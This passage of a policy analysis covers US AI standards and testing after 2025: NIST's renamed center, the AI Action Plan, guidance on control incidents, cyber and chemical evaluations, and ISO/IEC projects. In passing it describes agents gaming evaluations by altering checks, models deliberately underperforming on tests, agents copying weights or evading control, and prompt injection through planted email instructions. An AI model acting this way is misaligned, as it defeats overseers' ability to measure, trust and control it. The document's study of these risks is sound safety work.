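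The plan also directed the Commerce Department to convene the "NIST AI Consortium" to develop new measurement science. No group of that name existed yet. NIST still ran the AI Safety Institute Consortium, whose members had received new contract terms in March 2025. NIST did not give the consortium its new name until 29 May 2026, ten months after the plan.

The consortium now focuses on measurement, innovation and adoption, and promotes the use of American AI, although NIST says it will continue some of its earlier work. Existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST says foreign organisations may also apply, subject to screening.

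Six task groups share the work. One is drafting a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which NIST intends to submit to a standards body. Another writes templates for documenting datasets and models, a third looks for gaps in evaluation methods, and a fourth works on tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI systems. The other two show the change in priorities more clearly.

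NIST's Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) task group works with the US intelligence community's research agency. It studies problems including misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can rely on language models. NIST has orders to remove misinformation from its best-known AI guidance, but still studies the topic where it can present misinformation as a defect in a national security tool.

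NIST also restarted the old consortium's Chemical and Biological Security Task Group, which shares methods for measuring whether AI adds to the danger of chemical or biological attack. The AI Safety Institute had studied this misuse risk too. None of the six groups has loss of control as its stated subject, though the group on evaluation methods could take it up.

### National security tests

On frontier models, the plan closely follows Lutnick's June 2025 statement on the center but describes the dangers more broadly. It warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. This restores the nuclear and radiological weapons missing from Lutnick's statement. The plan also has the center lead tests for all these dangers, in partnership with developers and other agencies.

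The White House gave a strategic reason for testing American models, which is that the United States is ahead, so adversaries will likely soon have models with the same dangers. This gives even a government that dislikes regulation a reason to study misuse carefully, because officials need the results whether or not they intend to restrict anyone.

The Action Plan gives less support to work on loss of control. The testing passage refers to "novel security vulnerabilities", which might include a model's tendency to act against its operators, but it does not mention such behaviour in American systems. As in June, the explicit instruction to look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour applies to adversaries' AI.

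### The data center security standard

The plan calls for "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers" that serve the military and the intelligence agencies. These data centers must resist attack by the most capable foreign states. The Defense Department, the intelligence community, the National Security Council and NIST jointly lead the work on the standards.

In March 2026 NIST laid out a plan to first hold a workshop, then identify where existing standards fall short for AI, draft a baseline standard with extra requirements for more sensitive sites, and publish an overlay, which is a selection of NIST's existing security controls adapted to a particular setting. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends a similar route in its gap analysis. The think tank found that, except at classified sites, current standards rarely require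 enough protection against spying on the stray signals that equipment gives off.

The workshop took place on 22 and 23 July 2026. According to NIST's agenda (2026), Bennett Tomlinson of the center presented a framework for the planned standard, and outside groups presented their own proposals for protecting data centers, including from foreign states. The invitation, NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*, calls such protection a key part of "AI safety, security, and trustworthiness", so NIST staff could evidently still write "AI safety" on an official page a year after the renaming.

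The gap analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), followed within days. It compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. The threats it lists include stolen models, poisoned training data, tampered firmware and attacks between customers who share machines. It also discusses distillation, in which an attacker collects a model's answers and uses them to train a cheaper imitation. NIST took comments on the draft until 25 September.

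This document is groundwork for the standard. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to other work. Guo and Tomlinson expect it to lead to guidelines that would form part of a larger framework. As of early December 2026, NIST does not seem to have issued the standard.

Even a finished NIST text may not bind the sites the White House had in mind. By law, NIST's information security guidelines apply to national security systems only if the officials responsible for those systems approve. Like the AI RMF, the text would also be an American guideline until someone took it through a standards body.

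Almost all of this work protects AI from people who want to steal or sabotage it. Guo and Tomlinson are a partial exception. They treat AI agents as possible insider threats, alongside employees and contractors who abuse their access, because agents can act autonomously. Security engineers who accept this comparison have a reason to limit an agent's access even when no outside attacker is involved.

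### Research on interpretability, control and robustness

One passage in the plan suggests that the White House did not simply want to remove the concerns associated with AI safety. It states that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Developers know in general how language models work, it continues, but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes it hard to predict how any given system will behave, so using the system in defence or wherever lives are at stake is risky.

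The plan's remedy is research in interpretability, control, and robustness. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings lead to its outputs. Control covers methods of keeping an AI system within limits, including methods that work if the system does not cooperate. Robustness is the ability to perform properly under unusual or hostile conditions, such as when an attacker has altered the input. Interpretability and control are among the main lines of research on loss of control, although the plan does not use that term.

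The White House recommended a technology programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, with the center and the National Science Foundation as partners. It also wanted a national research plan to prioritize the programme's subjects, and proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security flaws. All three proposals were meant to make AI dependable enough for the government to use in national security.

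None of these actions involves turning the research into standards, although the plan does recommend standards for data centers and incident response. ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025), published the day the plan was released, lists the recommendations related to standards. They cover particular industries, data quality, data centers, incident response and international bodies. The list includes nothing from the passage on interpretability. The ten tasks on NIST's slide do not include the DARPA programme either.

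The reason may be technical. A standard has to specify something that different laboratories can check in the same way, and a committee has little to specify if researchers cannot yet explain why a model gives one answer rather than another. But the White House could have asked NIST to prepare for standards in these fields, for example by defining terms or comparing methods, and it did not.

Of robustness, interpretability and control, robustness has come closest to having standards. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems and ways to reduce the damage, now focused on AI agents. The draft is meant to inform other standards by providing a common vocabulary, and comments are open until 18 December. NIST had issued editions in 2024 and March 2025, before the plan, so the plan cannot have started this work. There seems to be no comparable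 document for interpretability. Some ideas from control research reached official guidance through cybersecurity.

### Incident response guidance

In the AI Action Plan, the White House asked NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in the standards, response frameworks and best practices of incident response teams. It gave as its reason that AI systems might fail and disrupt critical services. The plan did not mention agents that do things nobody told them to do.

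NIST held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants. Its report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, according to NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which says the AI Action Plan prompted the work. The bulletin, sent on 2 November, still lists an update of NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents as future work.

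NIST's center, by then called CAISSI, had published more specific advice in October with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

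The document's central term is "SI control incident". Such an incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and in doing so breaks limits the operator set on the task or to maintain human oversight. The definition therefore excludes actions that result from someone hijacking the agent with planted instructions or triggering a backdoor. The agencies also define a near-miss, in which the limits held but might easily have failed.

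They distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which the information or computer system is the target. The harm from a control incident may have nothing to do with computers. For example, an agent might move machinery or make payments without authorisation.

This definition comes close to loss of control as defined earlier, though it is wider, because it also includes brief episodes that the operator stops at once. Much of the advice would suit a laboratory worried about the more serious kind:

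- Give agents only the access they need, and limit communication between them so that they cannot coordinate without permission.
- Restrict the ways in which an agent could persist in a system or copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
- Expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses often.
- Build ways to block or shut down an agent quickly, and check that containment works before letting it resume.

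Other practices deal with preserving evidence, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

The October guidance is the best evidence among these products that a document written in security language can address loss of control, a danger that requires no human enemy. A spy agency helped write the guidance, which refers throughout to NIST's cybersecurity framework. However, it came fifteen months after the plan and goes well beyond what the White House had asked for, so the plan can explain at most part of it.

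### Codes of conduct and Chinese influence

The plan discusses international bodies under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". It names the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the ITU and ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. It does not name ISO or IEC, which fall under "others".

The White House supports cooperation among "like-minded nations" but argues that too many efforts by international bodies favour burdensome regulation or vague "codes of conduct" that promote cultural agendas at odds with American values. It adds that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

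The plan does not identify the codes it criticizes. One possible target is the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries, including the United States, adopted in 2023. It asks companies to assess dangers such as models helping with weapons or copying themselves. If the White House meant this code, its complaint covers a document on frontier risk. But the stated objection is to vagueness and cultural content, which an official could share while agreeing with everything the code says about weapons.

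Under the AI Action Plan, the State and Commerce Departments are to argue "vigorously" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The action does not name NIST, but NIST is part of Commerce and has taken on part of this task. On a slide in its March 2026 update, NIST quoted the instruction to justify its zero drafts, the preliminary texts it prepares for standards bodies, but ended the quotation after "promote innovation", omitting American values and authoritarian influence. Elsewhere in the presentation, one of ITL's aims is to position the United States "to dominate in the AI technical standards arena", and one of the center's is to shape the international environment in favour of American AI.

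These aims are commercial and strategic, and the passage on international bodies mentions no frontier risk that American delegates should raise. The plan also lists standards as part of the technology the United States should export to its allies, along with hardware, models and software.

The plan's biosecurity section does seek foreign adoption of a safeguard against misuse. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer is legitimate. The White House wanted to require American institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that make these checks, and called it "essential" to work with allies to get other countries to adopt such measures. But the section recommends only domestic actions, and these don't include having a US delegation propose a screening standard.

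## Which frontier risks does the center now test for and write guidance on?

In March 2026 NIST listed four kinds of evaluation that the center runs. The center measures general abilities such as mathematics and software engineering, measures dual-use abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, examines new Chinese models, and tests how well AI agents withstand attack. It publishes much of what it learns about Chinese models but gives most of its results on American models to the developers in confidence, so outsiders have to judge that work mainly from agreements, orders and guidelines.

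### Cyber risk and the voluntary agreements

A typical cyber evaluation gives a model a computer, either flawed software or a simulated network to attack, and a goal such as reading a protected file. A program can check whether the model succeeded. The test harms nobody, and other laboratories can repeat it. Few other frontier risks are so easy to measure, which may partly explain why hacking has become the best-covered risk in American policy.

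The center gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. It has renegotiated the institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That total includes evaluations done before and after release, and NIST does not break it down by model or risk.

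Developers frequently give the center a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A released model will normally refuse to plan an attack on a power company. Refusals show a tester how well the developer trained the model to refuse, but little about what it could do for someone who got around that training. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through TRAINS, the national security task force that the center still chairs.

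Developers can also waive their terms of service so that the center's staff may "jailbreak" a model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. The center reports what it finds to the developer, which can then fix the weakness before an attacker discovers it. The institute's 2024 agreements had the same purpose. The new terms stress national security and international competition, but someone testing for hacking ability would do much the same work under either set of terms.

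### The order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409 gave the most important decision about cyber risk to the National Security Agency (NSA). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

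The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and other defence officials. The Commerce Department has a say only at the design stage, when the three departments must consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. Trump's order does not mention the center.

The same departments had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. The partners get early access partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, and the public may have to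 wait longer. Trump specified that none of this authorizes a mandatory licence or approval.

An earlier draft gave the government a longer window of access, up to 90 days, though some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, raised concerns. The other notable change BGR found is that the May draft had the departments consult NIST's director without going through the Commerce Secretary.

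The NSA and the center now both work on cyber risk. The NSA uses secret tests to decide whether a model is good enough at hacking to come under the framework. The order left the center's own agreements in place, and they also cover chemistry and biology. A developer could give the same model to both the NSA and the center. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls it significant that an intelligence agency has the lead role in evaluating commercial AI, and warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models will meet the secret criteria.

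The White House announced in early August that the framework was finished, but did not publish it. Only the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, yet few people outside the government are known to have seen any version of the framework. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Federal agencies soon faced a lawsuit over the framework, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). The White House had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

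There is a good argument for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer who knows them can train a model to do well or deliberately badly, and an attacker can learn which abilities worry the government. Secrecy about who decides, and on what principles, is harder to defend. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the NSA's director for both setting the standard and applying it, which leaves nobody outside able to catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as the one MITRE runs for national security, should assess the tests, and that NIST should publish criteria for trusted partners. Under both changes, officials with security clearances would still make the final decision.

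The order covers fewer risks than the policy it replaced. Trump's definition of a covered frontier model depends only on cyber capabilities, while Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model also covered weapons of mass destruction and the evasion of human control. A model that gave expert help with a nerve agent but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside Trump's definition. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues see continuity with the voluntary commitments on safety and security testing that Biden's White House obtained from developers in 2023, "now reoriented around cybersecurity and national security concerns".

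Choosing to test cyber capabilities also limits what the government can learn about loss of control. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished the framework a few weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. A hacking benchmark can show whether a model is able to do this, but not how likely it is to do it unasked. Measuring that would take a test that gives an agent an ordinary task and an opportunity to misbehave.

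### Chemical and biological risk

The usual measure of risk for chemical and biological weapons is uplift, the extra help that a person gets from a model. A model that can recite a textbook on toxic chemistry may add little to the danger, because people can already find the textbook in a library.

The most direct method is an experiment on people. Human uplift studies compare performance with AI to performance under existing conditions, usually in a randomised controlled trial, according to the abstract of a study led by RAND, a research organisation, which Signature Science (2026) reproduces. The researchers recruit novices and assign them at random to two groups. One group may use the model as well as public sources such as search engines, while the control group has only the public sources. Uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates:

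uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Suppose each group has 50 people, and 12 succeed with the model compared with 5 without it. The uplift is 24% − 10%, or 14 percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 28 points. The model may have more than doubled the success rate or made no difference. A larger trial would narrow the range, but trials with laboratory work are slow and expensive, and developers release new models every few months.

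Results from different studies are also hard to compare. Gupta (2026) and ten co-authors note that existing studies differ in whom they count as a non-expert, which threats they cover, what the control group may use, how graders score the work, and what result should cause alarm. Any of these choices can change the result. For instance, a recent biology graduate may need the model less than a complete beginner, and so show less uplift. Gupta and the co-authors propose dividing a study into components that researchers can carry out independently, including selecting participants, defining the threat and making the statistical estimate.

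Choosing a control group also gets harder as AI spreads. If the group's public tools include last year's models, each new model may show only a small uplift, even while the total help available to a novice keeps growing. A government should allow the control group those older models if it wants to know whether a particular release adds to the danger, but not if it wants to know how far AI in general has changed the danger.

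On 24 November 2026 the center released the first public draft of its guidance *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801). NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027, so the draft is too recent to have changed how anyone tests. Its subject still shows an interest in misuse, since uplift presupposes a person who wants to do something and a model that helps them do it.

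The center can also buy laboratory studies. It selected Signature Science, a contractor with specialists in chemical and biological threats, for a basic ordering agreement on "AI safety" services. The company offers studies in which novice scientists carry out laboratory tasks with a model's help. It also has experts question models to see whether they reveal dangerous information that is otherwise hard to get. A basic ordering agreement sets the terms for future orders, so the selection does not show that the center has commissioned a study.

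A benchmark is quicker and cheaper because it needs no human participants. DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale AI released in October 2026 through its partnership with the center, has 600 questions on subjects including molecular design, synthesis and information handling. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions could come from either an honest chemist or someone planning to poison people, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests.

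Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally right about 50% of the time, and the best reached roughly 67%, FedScoop reports. The models' judgements of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of experts. Even when a model identified that a question might serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

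These results are only indirect evidence about uplift. A model's accuracy shows what help it can offer, but a novice may misunderstand a correct answer, fail to notice a wrong one, or lack the skill to carry out the procedure. The findings on refusals may be more useful in practice, because developers can change when a model refuses. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy but prevents outsiders from checking them.

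The center's list of national security evaluations does not mention nuclear or radiological weapons, although the AI Action Plan does. The Energy Department and its laboratories belong to TRAINS and could test for these risks in secret, as any serious test of nuclear weapons knowledge would require.

### Chinese models

The center published its first major evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025, in response to the AI Action Plan. It tested three models from DeepSeek against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models trailed in performance, cost, security and adoption, and that the performance gaps were largest on software engineering and cyber tasks.

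The security results are the most relevant to frontier risk. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. These measurements are useful whatever the motive for making them. The 8% also shows that leading American models were still vulnerable to a well-known technique.

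The evaluators also checked how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did so about four times as often as the American ones. This is a test for a kind of social harm, and the AI Safety Institute had no stated task to run it. The center has not published a similar test for political slant in American models, although the White House is also concerned about that.

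Later evaluations followed a similar plan. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. NIST reports that the model was only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 and was heavily censored when it answered in Chinese. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it to be about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI also assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, by combining its own tests with results that Z.ai had published.

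The most detailed public figures on hacking come from an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the center carried out with the British AI Security Institute in the summer of 2026. One test, ExploitBench, covers the stages of turning a software flaw into a working attack. According to NIST, Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable at hacking among models whose weights anyone can download. But Kimi K3 did not produce a full exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The leading American models did so in 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

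In the other test, the models attacked a simulated company network through a long sequence of steps that ended with stealing data. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The averages somewhat exaggerate its progress, because the later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge. The simulation had no active defenders, so the evaluators concluded only that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

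American officials can use these reports to see how close a competitor is, which is the interest the Commerce Department stressed in June 2025. The reports also measure a real misuse risk. A developer can withdraw a closed model or block an abusive customer, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The results also show that skilled people could do considerably more harm with the leading American models than with the competitor's, although the center presents this gap as an American lead.

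Unless the center resumes publishing its reports on AI systems, the public will lose the main source of government figures on these risks.

### Hijacked agents and cheating agents

An AI agent reads emails, web pages and files, and it cannot reliably tell information from instructions. An attacker can hijack the agent without touching the user's computer by hiding a command in something the agent will read. For example, if a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, one message might contain an instruction to forward every password the agent can find.

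The work on hijacking began before the center was renamed. In January 2025 the AI Safety Institute described experiments on an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while new attacks the testers developed succeeded up to 81% of the time. The institute concluded that testing only against known attacks gives developers false reassurance, since real attackers adapt.

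The center has since extended this research by building an imitation of Google's office software, filling it with thousands of realistic files written by language models, and sharing improved testing code with other evaluators. It also built an automated system that generates attacks, keeps the most successful ones and varies them. The system measures how much effort it takes to break a given model. NIST uses it to compare American and Chinese models, and reports that the Chinese ones are much more vulnerable.

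Guidance on agent security has moved more slowly. In January 2026 the center asked the public how developers and users should secure agents, including what threats are specific to agents, how to measure security, and how to limit and monitor an agent's access to other systems. It received about 400 submissions. It also held a workshop on classifying the tools that agents use. In March NIST described the resulting guidelines as upcoming. The center's Agent Standards Initiative focuses on the same questions and also aims at standards outside NIST.

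The request for comments covered more than hijacking. It listed attacks through planted text, attacks through corrupted training data, and cases where an agent harms security without being attacked, because it exploits loopholes in its instructions or pursues aims its developers did not intend. This third danger is close to loss of control, but the request treated it as a security risk. The request came nine months before the October 2026 guidance on control incidents.

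The center has also studied how agents cheat in evaluations. An agent asked to break into a test server may instead find a published solution online, and one asked to repair a program may alter the check that decides whether the repair worked. Both inflate the score, so an official who relies on it will overestimate the model's ability. The center treats cheating chiefly as a measurement problem.

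Researchers on loss of control also study this behaviour, because an agent that follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose may do the same outside a test, where more is at stake. The center's research could therefore help people who worry about agents escaping control, but a higher rate of cheating is not in itself evidence that a model would resist its operators.

### The AI 800 series

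The AI Safety Institute's main guideline on frontier risk was NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It advised developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure the risk, protect the model from theft, and decide before release whether the safeguards were good enough. The second draft, released in January 2025, included appendices that applied this advice to chemical and biological misuse and to cyberattacks, according to the table of contents on NIST's website.

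The comment period on this draft ended in March 2025, during the review of work done under Biden's order, and no final version seems to have followed. When NIST listed the center's guidelines a year later, it included AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 but not 800-1. There is also no known announcement of a withdrawal. The most likely explanation is that the center let the draft lapse, even though its subject, misuse, was what the Commerce Secretary had told the center to focus on.

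The draft on uplift may have replaced AI 800-1. NIST renumbered its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102. By the same pattern, AI 800-1 would have become SP 2400-801, the number that the uplift draft now has. NIST may simply have started a new sequence. But if the draft did replace AI 800-1, the center has replaced broad advice on managing misuse with narrower advice on measuring it. Advice on measurement suits an agency ordered to avoid burdening industry, because a developer can follow it without promising to delay or withhold a model.

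The three later documents fit this interpretation. They deal with testing methods, and most of their advice would apply equally to tests of dangerous knowledge, such as bioweapons, and tests of ordinary skills, such as spelling.

AI 800-2 is a draft guideline on automated evaluations, in which a program gives a model questions or tasks and scores the results. It is meant to make these tests valid, transparent and reproducible. A test is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. A cyber benchmark loses validity, for example, if its answers were in the model's training data. To make a test reproducible, an evaluator must record details such as the model's version, its tools and the number of attempts, since changing any of them can change the score. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026.

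AI 800-3 covers statistical models for evaluations. An AI model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly scores 60% on that test, but officials usually want to know how it would do on the much larger set of questions they might have asked. A statistical model can estimate this and show how uncertain the estimate is. The center's assessment of GLM-5.2 uses one such method, item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each AI model, so that a correct answer to a hard question counts for more.

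AI 800-4 covers monitoring AI systems after deployment. Users do things that testers never thought of, and a system may behave differently when it is connected to other software or when its developer updates it. Monitoring can catch accidents, misuse and loss of control, so AI 800-4 could apply to a broader range of risks than the other two. It does not commit the center to watching for any particular risk.

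### Loss of control, deception and social harm

The center has addressed loss of control more in guidance than in published tests. The strongest example is the October 2026 advice on control incidents, and the January 2026 request for comments on agents raised a similar concern.

None of the four kinds of evaluation in NIST's March list is about loss of control. The center still measures software engineering ability, which is relevant to one danger named in Biden's October 2024 memorandum, the automated development of dangerous models. But a high programming score does not show whether a model would copy itself without permission or interfere with attempts to shut it down. Some of the more than 40 evaluations may have included such tests, but if so, the results are confidential.

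Deception receives still less attention. The closest work is on cheating, because an agent that games a test and reports success has misled the tester, whatever its internal workings. The center would have a practical reason to go further. If a model can recognise a test and deliberately do badly, evaluators may conclude that it has no knowledge of nerve agents when it has a great deal. Every test of dangerous abilities, including the classified ones, depends on ruling this out.

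The center has mostly left social harm to others. It examines political narratives and censorship only in Chinese models. Elsewhere in NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) evaluates generated text, images and deepfakes, and runs a program on the positive and negative effects of deployed AI. The March list of the center's work contains nothing on discrimination or individual rights, which the AI Safety Institute had considered part of its field.

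The table compares the institute's mandate and work up to January 2025 with the center's published work since June 2025. "Absent" refers only to published work.

| Risk | The center's work since June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks using AI | Evaluations before and after release; the NSA separately designates covered frontier models | Kept and expanded |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Evaluations, DualChem, draft guidance on uplift | Kept |
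| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Not on the March 2026 list of evaluations, though the AI Action Plan includes them | Narrowed |
| General management of misuse by developers | AI 800-1 apparently never finished; newer guidance concentrates on measurement | Narrowed |
| Hijacking of AI agents | Automated attacks, comparisons between models, guidelines planned as of March 2026 | Kept and expanded |
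| Security weaknesses in Chinese models | Published evaluations of DeepSeek and later models | Added |
| Censorship and state narratives in Chinese models | Part of the same evaluations | Added |
| Copying of American models by distillation | Guidelines for developers planned as of March 2026 | Added |
| Loss of control | Advice on control incidents and a question in the request on agents; no published tests | Added in guidance, absent from tests |
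| Automated development of dangerous models | Only general tests of software engineering | Narrowed |
| Deception by models | Research on cheating in evaluations | Narrowed |
| Discrimination and harm to individual rights | None | Absent |
| Deceptive AI-generated content | None at the center; ITL tests deepfake detection | Absent from the center |

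## Which topics do US experts press in ISO and IEC committees?

American experts in ISO and IEC work mostly on vocabulary, testing methods and incident reporting. There is no known US proposal, from before or after June 2025, for a standard on weapons misuse or loss of control. But the public record is limited because SC 42 circulates most ballots and comments only to its members. The best single source is a list of projects that NIST showed in March 2026, which covers only the work of NIST's own staff and not that of the company experts who make up most of the delegation.

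### NIST's priorities in 2024 and 2026

NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (AI 100-5, 2024) is the fullest American statement of priorities. The Commerce Department wrote it with the State Department and other agencies because Biden's 2023 executive order required such a plan. It makes recommendations to companies, universities and civil society as well as to the government.

NIST sorted topics into three tiers based on how widely experts recognised the need for an international standard, how much global participation would help, how much early delivery mattered, and whether the science was ready. In March 2026, NIST presented the same three tiers but named fewer topics.

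| Tier | Topics in July 2024 | Topics named in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent and ready for standards | Terminology; testing (TEVV); security and privacy; transparency among those who build and use AI; origins of digital content; risk management; training data; incident response | Terminology; testing; security and privacy; transparency |
| Needed, but requiring more scientific work | Energy and other resource use; conformity assessment; datasets for testing | The same three |
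| Needed, but requiring significant foundational work | Interpretability and explainability; how people and AI systems work together; hardware performance | Interpretability and explainability; human-AI interaction |

None of the 14 topics in the 2024 plan is a frontier risk. The chapter on priorities does not mention weapons or systems that evade human control, although Biden's order named both. It comes closest in its discussion of testing. NIST thought red-teaming and tests for some risks, including "risks to safety or information integrity", might need further study before anyone could standardize them. It warned that a standard written ahead of the science might be "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent".

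In July 2024, NIST did not ask American experts to seek standards on frontier risk, even though the AI Safety Institute was at work and officials used the word "safety" freely. The absence of frontier risk from American priorities in 2026 therefore does not indicate a change.

No topic seems to have moved between tiers by March 2026. The top tier's list includes only half of its earlier topics, but it ends in an ellipsis, so NIST did not present it as complete. The omission of hardware probably also means little, since the 2024 plan's summary leaves it out too.

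NIST's current projects are a better guide than its 2026 slide to what it has dropped. Incident response is missing from the slide, but a NIST scientist is writing the international standard on incident reports. NIST also contributes to projects on risk management and data. The origin of digital content is the only topic missing from the top tier that also has no project on NIST's list. The Commerce Department removed the authentication of AI-generated content from the center's tasks in June 2025, which may be connected. But other groups were already standardizing metadata that records where an image or text came from in 2024, and NIST may have left the subject to them.

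The tiers thus outlived the order that produced them, which Trump revoked in January 2025. NIST's stated reasons for working on standards changed more than its topics did. The 2024 plan called for standards that users would see as neutral between nations, and it devoted a page to human rights and the needs of poorer countries. NIST's March 2026 presentation does not mention human rights, and says NIST wants the United States to be "preeminent" in AI standards and to combat "adversaries' growing influence".

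### The fifteen projects

The same presentation lists 15 projects or series that NIST contributes to. Fourteen belong to SC 42 or its joint groups with other committees. The other, on the security of AI systems, belongs to SC 27, the ISO and IEC subcommittee for information security.

In the table below, "general" marks a project on vocabulary, data or measurement that concerns no particular risk. "Several" marks a project that could cover misuse, accidents and loss of control. NIST describes its role for only one project, where it is editor, so "contributor" means only that the project is on the list.

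| Project | What it covers | Risk group | NIST's role | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22989, amendment | Terms for generative AI | General | Contributor | Under way by April 2024 |
| 42102 | Ways to describe AI methods and capabilities | General | Contributor | Ballot agreed April 2023 |
| 42003 | Guidance on applying ISO/IEC 42001 | Several | Contributor | Unclear |
| 25870 | Data for AI incident reports | Several | Editor | Approved spring 2025, registered July 2025 |
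| 42103 | Overview of synthetic data | General | Contributor | Approved April 2023 |
| 25058 | Evaluating the quality of AI systems | Accidents | Contributor | Published 2024 |
| 25570 | Assessing the reliability of AI systems | Accidents | Contributor | Ballot agreed October 2024 |
| 25568 | Addressing risks in generative AI | Several | Contributor | Ballot opened October 2024 |
| 25589 | Framework for teams of people and machines | General | Contributor | Ballot agreed October 2024 |
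| 4213 | Performance measures for tasks such as classification | General | Contributor | Ballot agreed April 2024 |
| 42119 series | Testing of AI, with two parts on red-teaming | Several | Contributor | Series created October 2024 |
| 23281 | Overview of language-processing tasks | General | Contributor | Under way by April 2024 |
| 23282 | Evaluating language-processing systems | General | Contributor | Under way by April 2024 |
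| 42007 | Schemes for checking that AI systems meet a standard | General | Contributor | Approved by October 2024 |
| 27090 | Security threats to AI systems | Misuse | Contributor | Begun 2022 |

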